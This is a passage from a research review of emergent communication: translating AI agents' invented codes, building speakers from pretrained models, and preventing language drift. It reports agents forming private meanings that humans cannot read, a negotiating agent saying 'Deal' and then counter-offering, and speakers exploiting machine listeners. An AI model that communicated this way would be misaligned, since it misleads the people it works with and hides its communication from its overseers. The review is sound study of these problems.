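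Results were similar in complete driving games. An agent drove alongside a recording of a human player and received translations of that player's messages. It earned an average reward of 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with the most common phrase and 1.35 with random phrases, compared with 1.93 when two agents played together. The completion rate was 67% with belief matching and 64% with random phrases, so the content of the messages had little effect on whether the cars got through. Because the recorded player could not react to the agent, the test covered only communication from the human to the agent.

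Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Learning Translations*, tried a translator with a live player. Their agent first invents a code in self-play. A program then goes through recorded exchanges from another group and works out what the agent would have sent in each speaker's place. A small network learns to convert each of these messages into the recorded one. The agent keeps its own skills and needs recordings only to learn the other group's conventions.

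For the human version, a player steered two cars through 70 recorded games, and the researchers treated each move as an instruction from the other car, such as "Accelerate". They then played with messages from three agents, without knowing which agent was sending them: one that translated, one that imitated the recordings, and one that sent random instructions. Only the translating agent guided the player effectively. This is encouraging, but the language had only three commands and the researchers were their own test subjects.

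### Translating without paired examples

Sometimes only the messages survive, for instance in an old log that doesn't record what the agents saw. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tested whether a translator can learn from a pile of messages and a separate pile of English captions, with no information about which belong together. It learns in three stages:

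1. A language model trains on a large amount of English.
2. It continues training on the agents' messages, so that it represents both languages in one space.
3. It translates sentences into the other language and back, and learns to recover the original. It also learns to repair sentences with missing or shuffled words.

The messages came from referential games with ten photographs, and each message had six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. Levy and colleagues varied the difficulty of the games by changing how the nine wrong photographs related to the target. They scored each translation against the closest of five human captions with BLEU (0 to 100) and against the photograph with CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text in the same space.

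| Wrong photographs | Agents' success | Symbols used | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 68% | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Each from a different category | 78% | 66% | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| Same broad category, such as animals | 77% | 73% | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Same category, such as giraffes | 71% | 56% | 7.4 | 0.180 |

Translations of untrained agents' messages scored 0.07 on BLEU, so the translator did extract some information from the trained agents' codes. The same system scored 5.7 when translating Chinese captions, despite having far fewer of them to train on. On CLIP score, even the best translations covered less than a third of the distance between untrained agents (0.151) and real captions (0.29).

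Levy and colleagues had expected harder games to produce more translatable codes, but the hardest game came second on BLEU and the next hardest came last. They suggest that agents choosing among giraffes relied on simple features such as the camera angle or the background, which gave them a small and predictable set of messages. Agents choosing among different animals sent more varied messages, which were harder to translate. A high translation score can therefore reflect a repetitive code as well as a human-like one. In all four games, the translator had already seen at least 93% of the test messages in training.

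Without paired examples, the translator can rely only on patterns of use, so it can easily confuse two things that occur about equally often and in similar contexts. In the Chinese test, it translated a caption about two zebras strolling on grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field," and a reader could not tell from the English alone that the animal was wrong.

### Pretraining a language model on agents' messages

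In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) pretrained a language model on agents' messages about photographs, then trained it on a small amount of Wikipedia text, 2 million tokens, in each of ten human languages. Pretraining on 2 million tokens of messages lowered the model's perplexity by 24.6% on average. Perplexity is roughly the number of words among which the model's prediction is split at each step.

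At that size, the messages were more useful than Spanish Wikipedia text. But increasing the amount to 30 million tokens lowered perplexity by only another 2.4% with messages, compared with 23.8% with Spanish. The control experiments, with 15 million tokens, help to explain where the benefit comes from:

| Pretraining text | Perplexity, Romanian | Perplexity, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
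| Agents' messages | 198 | 375 |
| The same messages with symbols in random order | 211 | 383 |
| Messages from an untrained speaker | 313 | 575 |

Shuffling the symbols within each message kept 81% of the benefit for Romanian and 89% for Hebrew, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on their order. Sequences of nested brackets, which have no meaning, also lowered perplexity. The benefit shows that the messages have statistical regularities useful for learning a human language. Like the scores that relabelling doesn't change, it can't show that any symbol means the same as a word. XferBench, the benchmark used in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, measures improvement in human-language modelling in much the same way.

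Yao and colleagues recognized that this test has little to do with meaning and added one with pictures. They trained a model to predict the agents' message for each photograph before it learned to write English captions. With 50,000 captions, BLEU rose from 26.3 to 27.2, about half the gain from pretraining on English captions. But they kept only the part of the model that processes images, since keeping the rest made the results worse. The agents' code evidently distinguishes features of pictures that are worth mentioning in a caption, though this doesn't show that it divides them up the way English words do.

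They also trained an ordinary translator on pairs of messages and captions for the same photographs. Across 200 saved versions of the agents, its score correlated with the benefit of pretraining at 0.83 for Hebrew and 0.76 for Romanian. Topographic similarity barely correlated with that benefit (0.003 and 0.03). These pairs are easy to make if the speaker still runs, because anyone can show it photographs that already have captions.

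### Where translation fails

A code may draw distinctions for which people have no short phrase. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents could tell pictures of pure noise apart, and no short English phrase matches a symbol that compares two such pictures. A translator that picks from a list will still return the closest phrase, even if it fits poorly. Fine distinctions also make it harder to translate human language into an agent's symbols. *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions into a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Internal Emergent Symbolic Representation?* (2025) had LLMs map human instructions to the regions an agent had learned to divide a maze into. The translation was perfect for the coarsest division, but errors became more common as the regions got smaller. When no phrase fits, it may be more honest to report patterns in the messages, as *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent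 Communication Interpretation* does, than to produce sentences.

Translation errors are more dangerous when the English is fluent, because readers can't see them. Levy and colleagues propose translating a message into English and back, then checking whether the listener still understands it. This would detect lost information, but a translator that consistently swaps "zebra" and "elephant" in both directions would pass.

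Recent work on language models has run into this problem on a larger scale. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal vector in English and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. The reconstructions capture 60–80% of the variation in the vectors, and the descriptions helped auditors find the causes of unwanted behaviour. But the descriptions also contain false details. When the model reads a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that further training of this kind makes descriptions more useful but adds more unsupported details.

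*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a scoring model ranked the true description of a vector above descriptions of other vectors in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same vector with one, two or four false claims, the model ranked the true one higher only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reconstruction rewards any wording that identifies the vector, even if some of the claims are false, so translations need to be checked against the facts of the situation.

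Finally, a translator works for only one set of agents, since separate training runs generally produce different codes. Levy and colleagues found that translation scores for the same photographs were almost uncorrelated across codes from different runs, which suggests that each code was hard to translate in its own way. Their translators took about 48 hours to train, twice as long as the agents. If the agents are retrained, belief matching can reuse its model of what people say, which doesn't depend on the agents, but the agents' half of the dictionary and the checks with human readers have to be redone.

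### When to translate

Translation is the right choice when the agents cannot be retrained, perhaps because another company owns them or because retraining would mean repeating an expensive safety approval. It also suits investigations of past behaviour, since retraining the agents would not show what their old messages meant. For new agents it is usually inefficient, given the earlier finding that inventing a language first and adding human labels later wastes samples.

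The choice of method should depend on the available data. If people have played the same task, belief matching is the best option because it also measures how bad each match is. If the speaker can still be run on captioned situations, an ordinary translator can be trained on pairs of messages and captions. Unsupervised translation makes sense only when neither is possible, and its output is better treated as a hint about a message's topic than as a record of what the agents communicated. A human teammate who has to act on details, such as which side a car is coming from, needs agents that send those details in a language that humans and agents share.

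## Building the speaker from a pretrained language model

A speaker built on a pretrained language model can write English before it plays any games, but it still has to learn which of the many true sentences about a situation will help the listener.

The top-down approach uses reward to teach the speaker this choice. In their 2020 clip-art study, Lazaridou and colleagues separated how to say something, which a model learns from human text, from what to say, which it learns from the game. The approach is meant for tasks that have no suitable recorded human messages, but for which general text or picture captions exist. Their language model was a small captioning network, so the scores don't indicate what current models can do. The study is still the most useful comparison available, because speakers of several designs played the same game and were then tested with human listeners.

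### Three ways to add reward to a captioner

The researchers made 1,000 easy and 1,000 difficult test pairs from the Abstract Scenes collection. The two scenes in a difficult pair were more alike. The reward was 1 if the listener chose the target and −1 if it chose the other scene. The captioner had learned from human captions to describe one scene at a time, with a vocabulary of 2,685 words, so on its own it would describe the target the same way whatever the other scene showed.

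Reward fine-tuning further trains the captioner's own weights with REINFORCE. Adding a second picture to a trained captioner's input is not simple, so the researchers gave the speaker only the target picture. It could learn which kinds of detail usually help, but it could not adapt a sentence to the other picture. They tried this with and without a KL penalty to keep the speaker close to the original captioner.

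Joint training, which the paper calls multi-task learning, minimizes a weighted sum of the captioning and game errors, as in Havrylov and Titov's work. Here the weight λ applies to the error on human captions, and the researchers tried λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. The reward again changes the model parameters that produce the words.

Reranking freezes the captioner once it has learned from the human captions. In each round, the captioner samples 20 sentences about the target, and a small additional network, which sees both scenes, picks the one to send. Reward trains only this network, so it can change which sentence the speaker sends but not which sentences the captioner writes. Learning is also easier, because the speaker chooses once among 20 sentences instead of choosing among 2,685 words at every step.

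### Scoring the candidate sentences

The study compared two rerankers. The product-of-experts reranker multiplies a learned preference by the captioner's own probability:

π(s | u, t) ∝ p_task(s | u, t) · p_cap(s | uₜ)^λ

Here s is one of the 20 sentences, u the pair of scenes, t the position of the target and uₜ the target scene. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. To calculate p_task, the network merges the two scenes into one vector, compares it with each sentence and turns the 20 results into probabilities. The captioner's probabilities count fully when λ = 1, but when λ = 0 they only affect which sentences are proposed.

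The noisy-channel reranker replaces the learned preference with an estimate of what the listener will do:

π(s | u, t) ∝ p(t | s, u) · p_cap(s | uₜ)

The first factor is the estimated chance that a listener who reads sentence s will pick the target. The network compares the sentence with each scene separately, and the chances for the two scenes add up to 1. Linguists have long used similar formulas to model speakers who anticipate how a listener will interpret them. Those models usually take the listener as given, whereas this speaker learns its model of the listener from reward.

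Suppose the captioner proposes three sentences:

| Candidate | Captioner's probability | Estimated chance that the listener finds the target | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mike is wearing a hat" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Jenny is scared of the bear" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| "Mike and Jenny are sitting" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

The speaker sends the sentence about the bear because it has the highest product. The captioner alone would have selected the sentence about the hat, which both scenes show. But the margin is narrow. If the estimate for the bear sentence were 0.8, its product would be 0.24 and the speaker would send the uninformative hat sentence. Including the captioner's probability discourages odd sentences, but it can also keep the speaker from sending a useful sentence that is less common.

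### What people understood

Each speaker in the main comparison trained with a joint listener. The researchers then collected 400 human judgements per speaker on the difficult pairs.

| Speaker | Success with trained partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Captioner without reward | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reward fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 |
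| Joint training, λ = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Joint training, λ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Fixed rule choosing among human captions | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Whenever training with reward changed the captioner itself, the speaker did better with its partner, but people understood it worse than they understood the captioner without any reward. A designer who looked only at the partner's scores would have chosen the invented code, or joint training if the messages had to start from English.

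Among the speakers that wrote their own sentences, only the noisy-channel reranker did significantly better with people than the plain captioner. The best product-of-experts version beat the captioner by three points, which is about one standard error. The noisy-channel reranker also came close to a rule that was given human captions of both scenes and sent the target caption that shared the fewest words with the other scene's captions. Higher scores are possible, since people scored 97% in the earlier test with well-chosen human captions.

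The noisy channel may have done better with people because its learned factor can favour a sentence only by matching it more closely to one scene than to the other. The product of experts can favour a sentence for any reason that improves its score with its partner, which would fit its higher score with the partner and lower score with people. The experiment did not test this explanation. The noisy channel also learns its own representations of words, so it could develop private meanings too.

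Better candidate sentences helped both rerankers. When they chose among human captions of the target, success with people rose to 0.93 for the product of experts and 0.88 for the noisy channel. Lazaridou and colleagues expected rerankers to improve as the language models that supply their sentences improved. However, the earlier experiment on true captions showed that a speaker and a joint listener can attach private meanings even to human captions.

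### Rewards from a fixed listener

A listener trained jointly with the speaker learns new meanings as fast as the speaker introduces them. If the speaker starts to say "tree" for the ground, the listener can adapt, and both agents keep earning reward. With a fixed listener, the speaker loses reward whenever the new usage misleads the listener.

The researchers trained a listener on the human captions that the rule had selected, then froze its weights. After that, the listener only played the game and supplied rewards. The researchers retrained four of the speakers this way.

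| Speaker | People, after training with joint listener | People, after training with fixed listener | Fixed listener itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Joint training, λ = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Noisy channel | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Reward fine-tuning gained six points, and the product of experts gained five. If each score again comes from 400 judgements, both gains are just under two standard errors, so they are plausible but not certain. The noisy channel's score hardly changed, and joint training did slightly worse.

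Even with the fixed listener, the two designs that let reward change the captioner scored below the 0.78 of the captioner without reward. In this study, protecting the language model mattered more than the choice of listener. The joint-training speaker also adapted to the fixed listener's quirks, succeeding with it 80% of the time but with people only 68% of the time.

### Sentences the base model never proposes

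A reranker can't send a sentence that isn't among its candidates. If each independent sample has a 10% chance of being useful, 20 samples contain at least one useful sentence with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. If the chance is 1%, that probability falls to 18%, and the speaker would need about 210 samples to reach 88%.

Lazaridou and colleagues saw this as the main weakness of their method. It worked with a captioner trained to describe these scenes, but they expected poor results from a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples might be unrelated to the situation. Their captioner had a milder version of this problem, because it proposed sentences without access to the other scene. Current vision-language models can take both pictures and a description of the task as input, which should make useful candidates much more common.

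Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026), in *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, estimated how much such models could gain from better choices of message. They gave each of two to six speakers a different view of a scene and a question about it. Each speaker wrote a message of up to about 60 words, and a listener that saw no pictures chose an answer based on the messages. All the agents were copies of the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B. On questions that the researchers' screening had found impossible to answer without the pictures, the listener was right 28.7% of the time. A single copy that saw all the views scored 38.7%. When the researchers sampled several sets of messages per question and kept the one that worked best with the listener, accuracy rose to 58.9%.

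Chaudhuri and Ghosh conclude that language can carry the needed information and that the difficulty is getting the models to write the right words. But the 58.9% is an upper bound, because the selection used the correct answer. Some of the gain must be luck, since a listener that guesses differently after each set of messages will sometimes guess right. The same selection raised accuracy from 51.0% to 75.3% on questions that a model could answer without any picture. That 24-point gain is close to the 26-point gain on the hardest questions, which required several views. A real reranker, which has to choose without knowing the answer, would probably gain much less.

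### An early attempt with a multilingual model

Steinert-Threlkeld, Zhou and colleagues (2022) named the broader idea in a position paper, *Emergent Communication Fine-Tuning (EC-FT) for Pretrained Language Models*. They proposed communication games as an additional training stage for language models that had learned only from text. They argued that text alone does not teach a model to use language for a purpose. The experiments that followed are now mainly of historical interest because the model and the training method are dated.

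The main experiment was about translation. Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, used mBART, a model pretrained on text in 25 languages. If an English sentence and a Nepali sentence both have to identify the same picture, they reasoned, the model should come to represent the two sentences in similar ways, and this should help it translate between them. Training had three stages:

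1. The model learned from English captions, both to produce them and to pick the matching picture.
2. Its text-writing half became the speaker in a referential game, and its text-reading half became the listener. The speaker wrote in English or the other language at random, with a KL penalty against drift. Both halves kept learning.
3. The model practised translation on sentences it had translated itself, a standard method when no human translations are available.

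In one version, the speaker was given the target picture. In the other, it was given an English caption of the picture and had to express the content in either language. The table gives BLEU scores on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over translation into and out of English.

| Language | Translation practice only | Game with pictures | Game with English captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 14.90 | 15.30 | 15.58 |
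| German | 22.39 | 21.93 | 22.42 |
| Nepali | 3.60 | 3.43 | 4.14 |
| Sinhala | 2.95 | 0.04 | 3.02 |

The caption version did better in all four languages, but the gains for German and Sinhala were negligible. With pictures, Sinhala translation collapsed. mBART had never processed pictures, and Downey and colleagues suspect that this input was too different from the text representations it would later need. Each figure is the best of three training runs, and results varied considerably between runs.

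The gain for Nepali, about 15%, is the most notable, although a score of 4 still means very poor translation. An earlier version with the same title, by Downey, Liu and colleagues (2022), reported a gain of 31% from Nepali into English, compared with about 17% in the final version. The game-trained models also had an extra stage of caption training, so communication may not account for all of the improvement. The experiments showed that a large pretrained model could take part in this kind of training, but nobody tested whether people could still understand the messages it sent in the game.

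### Larger speakers and frozen listeners

Later work mostly returned to pictures and gave the speaker a frozen listener with broad knowledge of human language. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) started from a captioner based on GPT-2 and used CLIP as the listener. The captioner had to describe a picture so that CLIP could pick it out from 100, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability that CLIP gave the right picture. This stage used no human captions and updated the captioner's own weights.

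People then used the captions to try to find a picture among nine similar ones, with 500 sets of pictures per type of caption. They succeeded 36.2% of the time with the original captions and 47.6% with the reward-trained ones. This improvement was not guaranteed, because captioners and retrieval models can share biases that people lack. The reward-trained captions also beat human-written ones (42.8%), but the human captions came from web pages and often made little sense elsewhere. One read "digital art selected for the #", while the trained captioner mentioned a boy in a pond for the same picture. The training nearly halved the BLEU score against these human captions, from 7.3 to 3.9, so a designer choosing by BLEU would have rejected the more useful speaker.

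More recently, *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* compared versions of a speaker built from Molmo, a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters. The speaker had to describe a marked object so that a listener could point to it. Some versions earned reward from a frozen copy of Molmo that pointed to the object it predicted was being described. Others used a listener trained to predict where a person would look after each word. All versions were trained with REINFORCE and a KL penalty.

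| Speaker | Success with people | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Reward for a correct final choice | 86.0% | 18.1 |
| Reward if the predicted gaze ever reaches the target | 80.0% | 9.5 |
| Reward for each word that brings the gaze closer | 75.5% | 4.0 |
| Human descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 |

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* found the largest gain in success with the simplest reward, but that speaker also used more words than before. The speakers trained on predicted gaze gave shorter descriptions, and one used nearly as few words as a person, though it was no more successful than the original model. Another speaker earned reward only for words up to the moment when the machine listener first pointed at the target. Its descriptions shrank to two words and success with people fell to 66.8%, since a machine listener can find the target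 from less information than people need.

These results differ sharply from those of 2020, when changing the language model's weights made it less useful to people. Several changes could explain the difference. CLIP and Molmo were trained on far more human language than the old fixed listener, and the new speakers started with much better English. Molmo's training also changed only a small set of added weights, and the captioner's weights were updated in very small steps. No experiment has separated these causes, so we can't yet conclude that large models are safe from drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that reward training on tasks new to a language model still makes its language drift.

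*Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025) still trains the speaker and listener together, rewarding the speaker with the probability that the listener assigns to the correct picture. This reward is more detailed than a win or a loss, but it doesn't stop the listener from adapting to the speaker's habits.

### Several speakers, one reward

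When several speakers share a reward and the listener answers correctly, training reinforces a useless message as strongly as the one that contained the answer. Chaudhuri and Ghosh compared several remedies while training their speakers against a frozen listener. One remedy removes each message in turn, measures how far the listener's probability for the right answer falls, and gives extra credit to speakers whose messages made a large difference.

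On the questions that required pictures, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 34.7% with a plain shared reward and to 35.2% with individual credit. The half-point difference between the two methods is well within chance for 677 questions. Speakers with individual credit wrote 108 words on average, far over the 60-word budget, while those with the shared reward wrote 49. Another remedy, which compared each message with alternatives from the same speaker, lowered accuracy to 21.9%, below that of the untrained speakers.

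The choice of training questions also mattered. When Chaudhuri and Ghosh added questions that the listener could answer without the messages, accuracy with individual credit fell from 35.2% to 27.2%, because speakers were rewarded for answers that did not depend on their messages. A designer can avoid this by first running the listener without messages and leaving out the questions it gets right. The study had no human readers, and the listener was the same model as the untrained speakers, so the gains may partly depend on tendencies that the copies share.

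### Learning from sentences that worked

A speaker can also use the idea behind reranking during training. It writes several messages and trains on the ones that work in the game, so that it later needs to write only one.

*Vision-Language Model Dialog Games for Self-Improvement* (Konyushkova, Kaplanis and colleagues, 2025) used two copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash. One copy asked questions to find out which of four pictures the other was looking at. The researchers kept a dialogue only if the guess was right wherever the target appeared in the list, which removed many lucky guesses. Training on 275 question-and-answer pairs from one picture collection raised success on that collection from 18.4% to 23.6%. It also raised accuracy on a separate set of yes-or-no questions about pictures from 73.0% to 83.4%. The model trained on its own ordinary sentences, which should limit how much its language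 changes in one cycle, but the researchers did not test this with people.

Training a speaker only on success does not reward brevity. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) explicitly extends the 2020 programme to games that repeat the same four pictures. People in such games quickly settle on short names, but current models tend to repeat long descriptions. Vaduguru and colleagues had the speaker, Gemma-3-12B, write four descriptions each time and tested them on a listener model. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest successful description over every longer or unsuccessful one.

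With human listeners and photographs, messages became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by about 15%. By the last time a picture came up, people also responded faster to this speaker than to speakers that kept their descriptions long. The preference had to include both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success wrote messages that grew by 7% over a game, and with one trained only for brevity, a simulated listener's accuracy was close to chance.

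These short names are a kind of private convention. The human partner watches them develop and can follow each step, but someone who joins later or reads only the end of the log may not know what the names refer to. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of telling a returning visitor to meet "on the patio", which is enough only if the visitor already knows which patio is meant.

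## Keeping a pretrained speaker's language from drifting

A reranker's sentences stay English because reward never changes the language model that writes them. When reward trains the model's weights, the designer needs another way to keep the language from drifting. The best-known example of such drift is a 2017 experiment at Facebook, which the press widely misreported.

### The negotiating agents

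In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built agents that bargained in English over a total of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. If they failed to agree on a division, both got nothing.

The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This made them fluent but too willing to compromise, so the researchers trained them further through self-play to score points. When both agents kept learning, their language diverged from English, which the paper mentions in one sentence without an example. The famous example, which the fact-checking site Snopes quotes from a magazine report, includes the words "Balls have zero to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that the agents had no reward for sticking to English. As an illustration, he said that repeating "the"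 five times might come to mean five copies of an item, but he did not decode the actual message.

Two measures prevented the drift. Only one agent learned from reward, while its partner, a model trained to imitate people, stayed frozen. The learning agent also received one update on human dialogues after every four updates on reward. Its perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and nearly all the new sentences it wrote were fluent.

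Its average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 points against the frozen partner but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, largely because more people walked away without a deal. The strongest version, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before each reply, frustrated people with its habit of saying "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the human dialogues that partners rarely keep bargaining after such words. The English was intact, but people could no longer rely on "Deal" to mean that the agent had accepted their offer, which is a form of pragmatic drift.

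The press gave a different account. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) noted that the Sun had asked "Are machines taking over?" and that an Australian channel had spoken of an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Independent wrote that Facebook had shut down the chats, but that the researchers had not panicked. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) pointed out that other outlets had wrongly reported that Facebook had shut down the whole program. Mike Lewis told Snopes that the team had stopped some experiments because the agents weren't using English as people do, then changed the training and continued the project. He said the drift was neither important nor particularly surprising.

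### A game that measures drift

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there is no single correct thing to say. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) solves this with a translation game. The speaker translates a French sentence into English, and the listener translates that English into German. Both agents first learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks, then played the game with the captions of 30,000 pictures, which exist in all three languages.

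The speaker's reward was the log probability that the listener gave to the correct German sentence, and the listener learned directly from that sentence. This training did not use the correct English caption, so the researchers could use it to measure how far the messages had drifted. They also limited each message to the length of the French sentence, because the speaker otherwise tended to repeat the same word.

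The table gives BLEU scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The reward-trained results are averages of three runs.

| Training in the game | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward and general language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward, general language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |
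| Reward and caption language model | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Reward, caption language model and images | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Training the speaker on reward alone improved the German by 8 points but lowered the English by 15. Freezing the speaker preserved the English, but the speaker then couldn't adapt from talks to captions or learn what helped the listener, and the German stayed 5.5 points below the best results for constrained speakers.

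To keep the messages English, Lee and colleagues added a reward for fluency, the log probability of the message under a separate language model:

R = log p_listener(German | message) + β_LM log p_LM(message)

A model trained on Wikipedia text recovered 9 of the 15 lost points, and one trained on picture captions recovered nearly 13. The German also improved. Staying close to English may have helped because the listener already understood English but had to learn each new private usage from scratch.

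### Why fluent English can lose its meaning

The fluency reward depends only on the message, not on the French sentence. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion". The speaker could get a high fluency reward for saying "democracy is a political system" instead, and the listener could learn to translate that into the German for two elephants and a lion.

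The trained speakers showed milder versions of this. When the correct English was "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table", the speaker trained on reward alone wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and repeated "table" five more times. The listener still produced the German word for "man", although the message didn't contain "man". With the fluency reward, the message became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks. This is closer to English, but "black" is missing from both the message and the German.

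Such losses were common. When the correct English contained an adjective, the speaker trained on reward alone used that adjective 32% of the time, and the speaker with the general fluency reward did so only 21% of the time. Leaving out an adjective rarely makes a sentence less fluent. The fluency reward also favoured words that are frequent in general text, which explains the quotation marks.

One speaker trained on reward alone came to use "punk" to mean "child". It wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose correct English contained "child", and the listener translated this correctly. Nothing in the training data linked the two words. Lee and colleagues also saw such swaps with the fluency reward, though less often.

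To tie messages to their meaning, the researchers rewarded the speaker partly for how well each message fitted the picture that the French caption described. A separate model, trained to match captions with pictures, scored the fit. The speaker then used the right adjective 33% of the time, and the researchers saw no swaps like "punk". The message about the old man mentioned the black jacket again.

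The image reward raised the English score in all five comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.0 points with a fluency reward and by 1.8 without one. With three runs per method, each gain is less than two standard errors, but gains in all five comparisons are unlikely to be chance. The differences were significant in the researchers' test, but it compared sentences from only one run of each method, so it could not account for differences between runs.

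The method needs a picture for every training sentence, and it only preserves meanings that pictures show. For example, "The man will leave tomorrow" and "the man left yesterday" could fit the same photograph.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty compares the speaker with a frozen copy of the language model it started from. Training maximizes

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(m | x) − log π₀(m | x) ]

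Here π is the speaker in training, π₀ the frozen copy, x the situation and m a message drawn from the speaker. The weight β controls the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the speaker always sends the same message in a given situation, the divergence is −log π₀(m | x), so it depends only on how unlikely that message is under the original model.

Suppose a private code earns a reward of 1.0 at a divergence of 12 from the original model, and a plain English sentence earns 0.8 at a divergence of 1. The original model would send the code about 6 times in a million and the sentence 37% of the time.

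| β | Code: 1.0 − 12β | Plain sentence: 0.8 − β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The two are equal when 0.2 = 11β, so the code scores higher whenever β is below about 0.018. This threshold depends on the size of the rewards. If the rewards in the same game were ten times larger, the threshold would be about 0.18, so a weight that worked in one task may have no effect in another.

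If β is too high, the speaker instead sticks to what it would have said anyway and learns nothing from the game. Suppose a more informative English sentence earns a reward of 0.9 at a divergence of 3. It beats the code when β is above 0.011, but it beats the plain sentence only when β is below 0.05. A designer therefore has to try several values of β and read the messages each one produces.

Whether the penalty protects meaning depends on the frozen model's input. If the model receives only text, "the tent is on the left" and "the tent is on the right" may be equally likely, so swapping them does not increase the penalty. If it also receives the picture, it might give the true sentence a probability of 0.9 and the false one 0.1, and the swap would then raise the divergence from 0.1 to 2.3.

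Penalizing drift from a frozen captioner can't prevent agents from developing a private code made of true sentences, even if the captioner is given the picture. If the captioner assigns equal probability to five true captions, a speaker that always chooses a particular one incurs a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.6, whether that choice helps human readers or signals something only its partner understands. In the clip-art game, where the frozen captioner was given the target picture, the penalty recovered only part of the performance human listeners had lost because of reward training.

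### Seeded iterated learning

Other methods change the course of training instead of the reward. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, adapted an idea from research on how human languages pass from one generation to the next:

1. Copy the current speaker, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher and a copy of the listener for reward, but only for a limited number of steps.
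3. Have the teacher write its most likely message for each of many situations.
4. Train the student to imitate these messages, again for a limited number of steps.
5. Let the student's listener adapt to the student, then start again from step 1.

The student has little time to learn, so it should pick up the teacher's regular patterns before its oddities. The results fit this explanation, since in most rounds the student's messages after imitation were more probable as English than the teacher's.

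Lu and colleagues tested seeded iterated learning in the French-English-German game, where their pretrained agents scored 29.4 BLEU for English and 15.7 for German. Training on reward alone raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Limiting message length reduced the English loss only to 6.0 points. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. A picture-matching test also showed no loss of meaning.

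The main alternative to seeded iterated learning was to mix human examples into reward training. With a low weight on the examples, the German score rose by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Higher weights stopped the drift but reduced the gain in German, leaving it up to 3.6 points below the gain from seeded iterated learning. Training on human examples also ties the speaker to whatever text is available, which here was talks rather than captions. In seeded iterated learning, the teacher's messages come from the task itself.

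The method has to continue for as long as reward training does. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went on with reward alone, the English score soon fell sharply. The method also has no direct link to human meaning after the start. If a teacher always said "punk" for "child", the student could learn this as easily as a correct word, because the pattern is regular. Short periods of reward training make such a swap less likely to take hold, and long periods gave worse results in a simpler game with an artificial language.

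The follow-up paper *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports that mixing in human examples can lead to a collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning makes the model worse at predicting human text. It recommends combining the two methods.

### Training on several tasks

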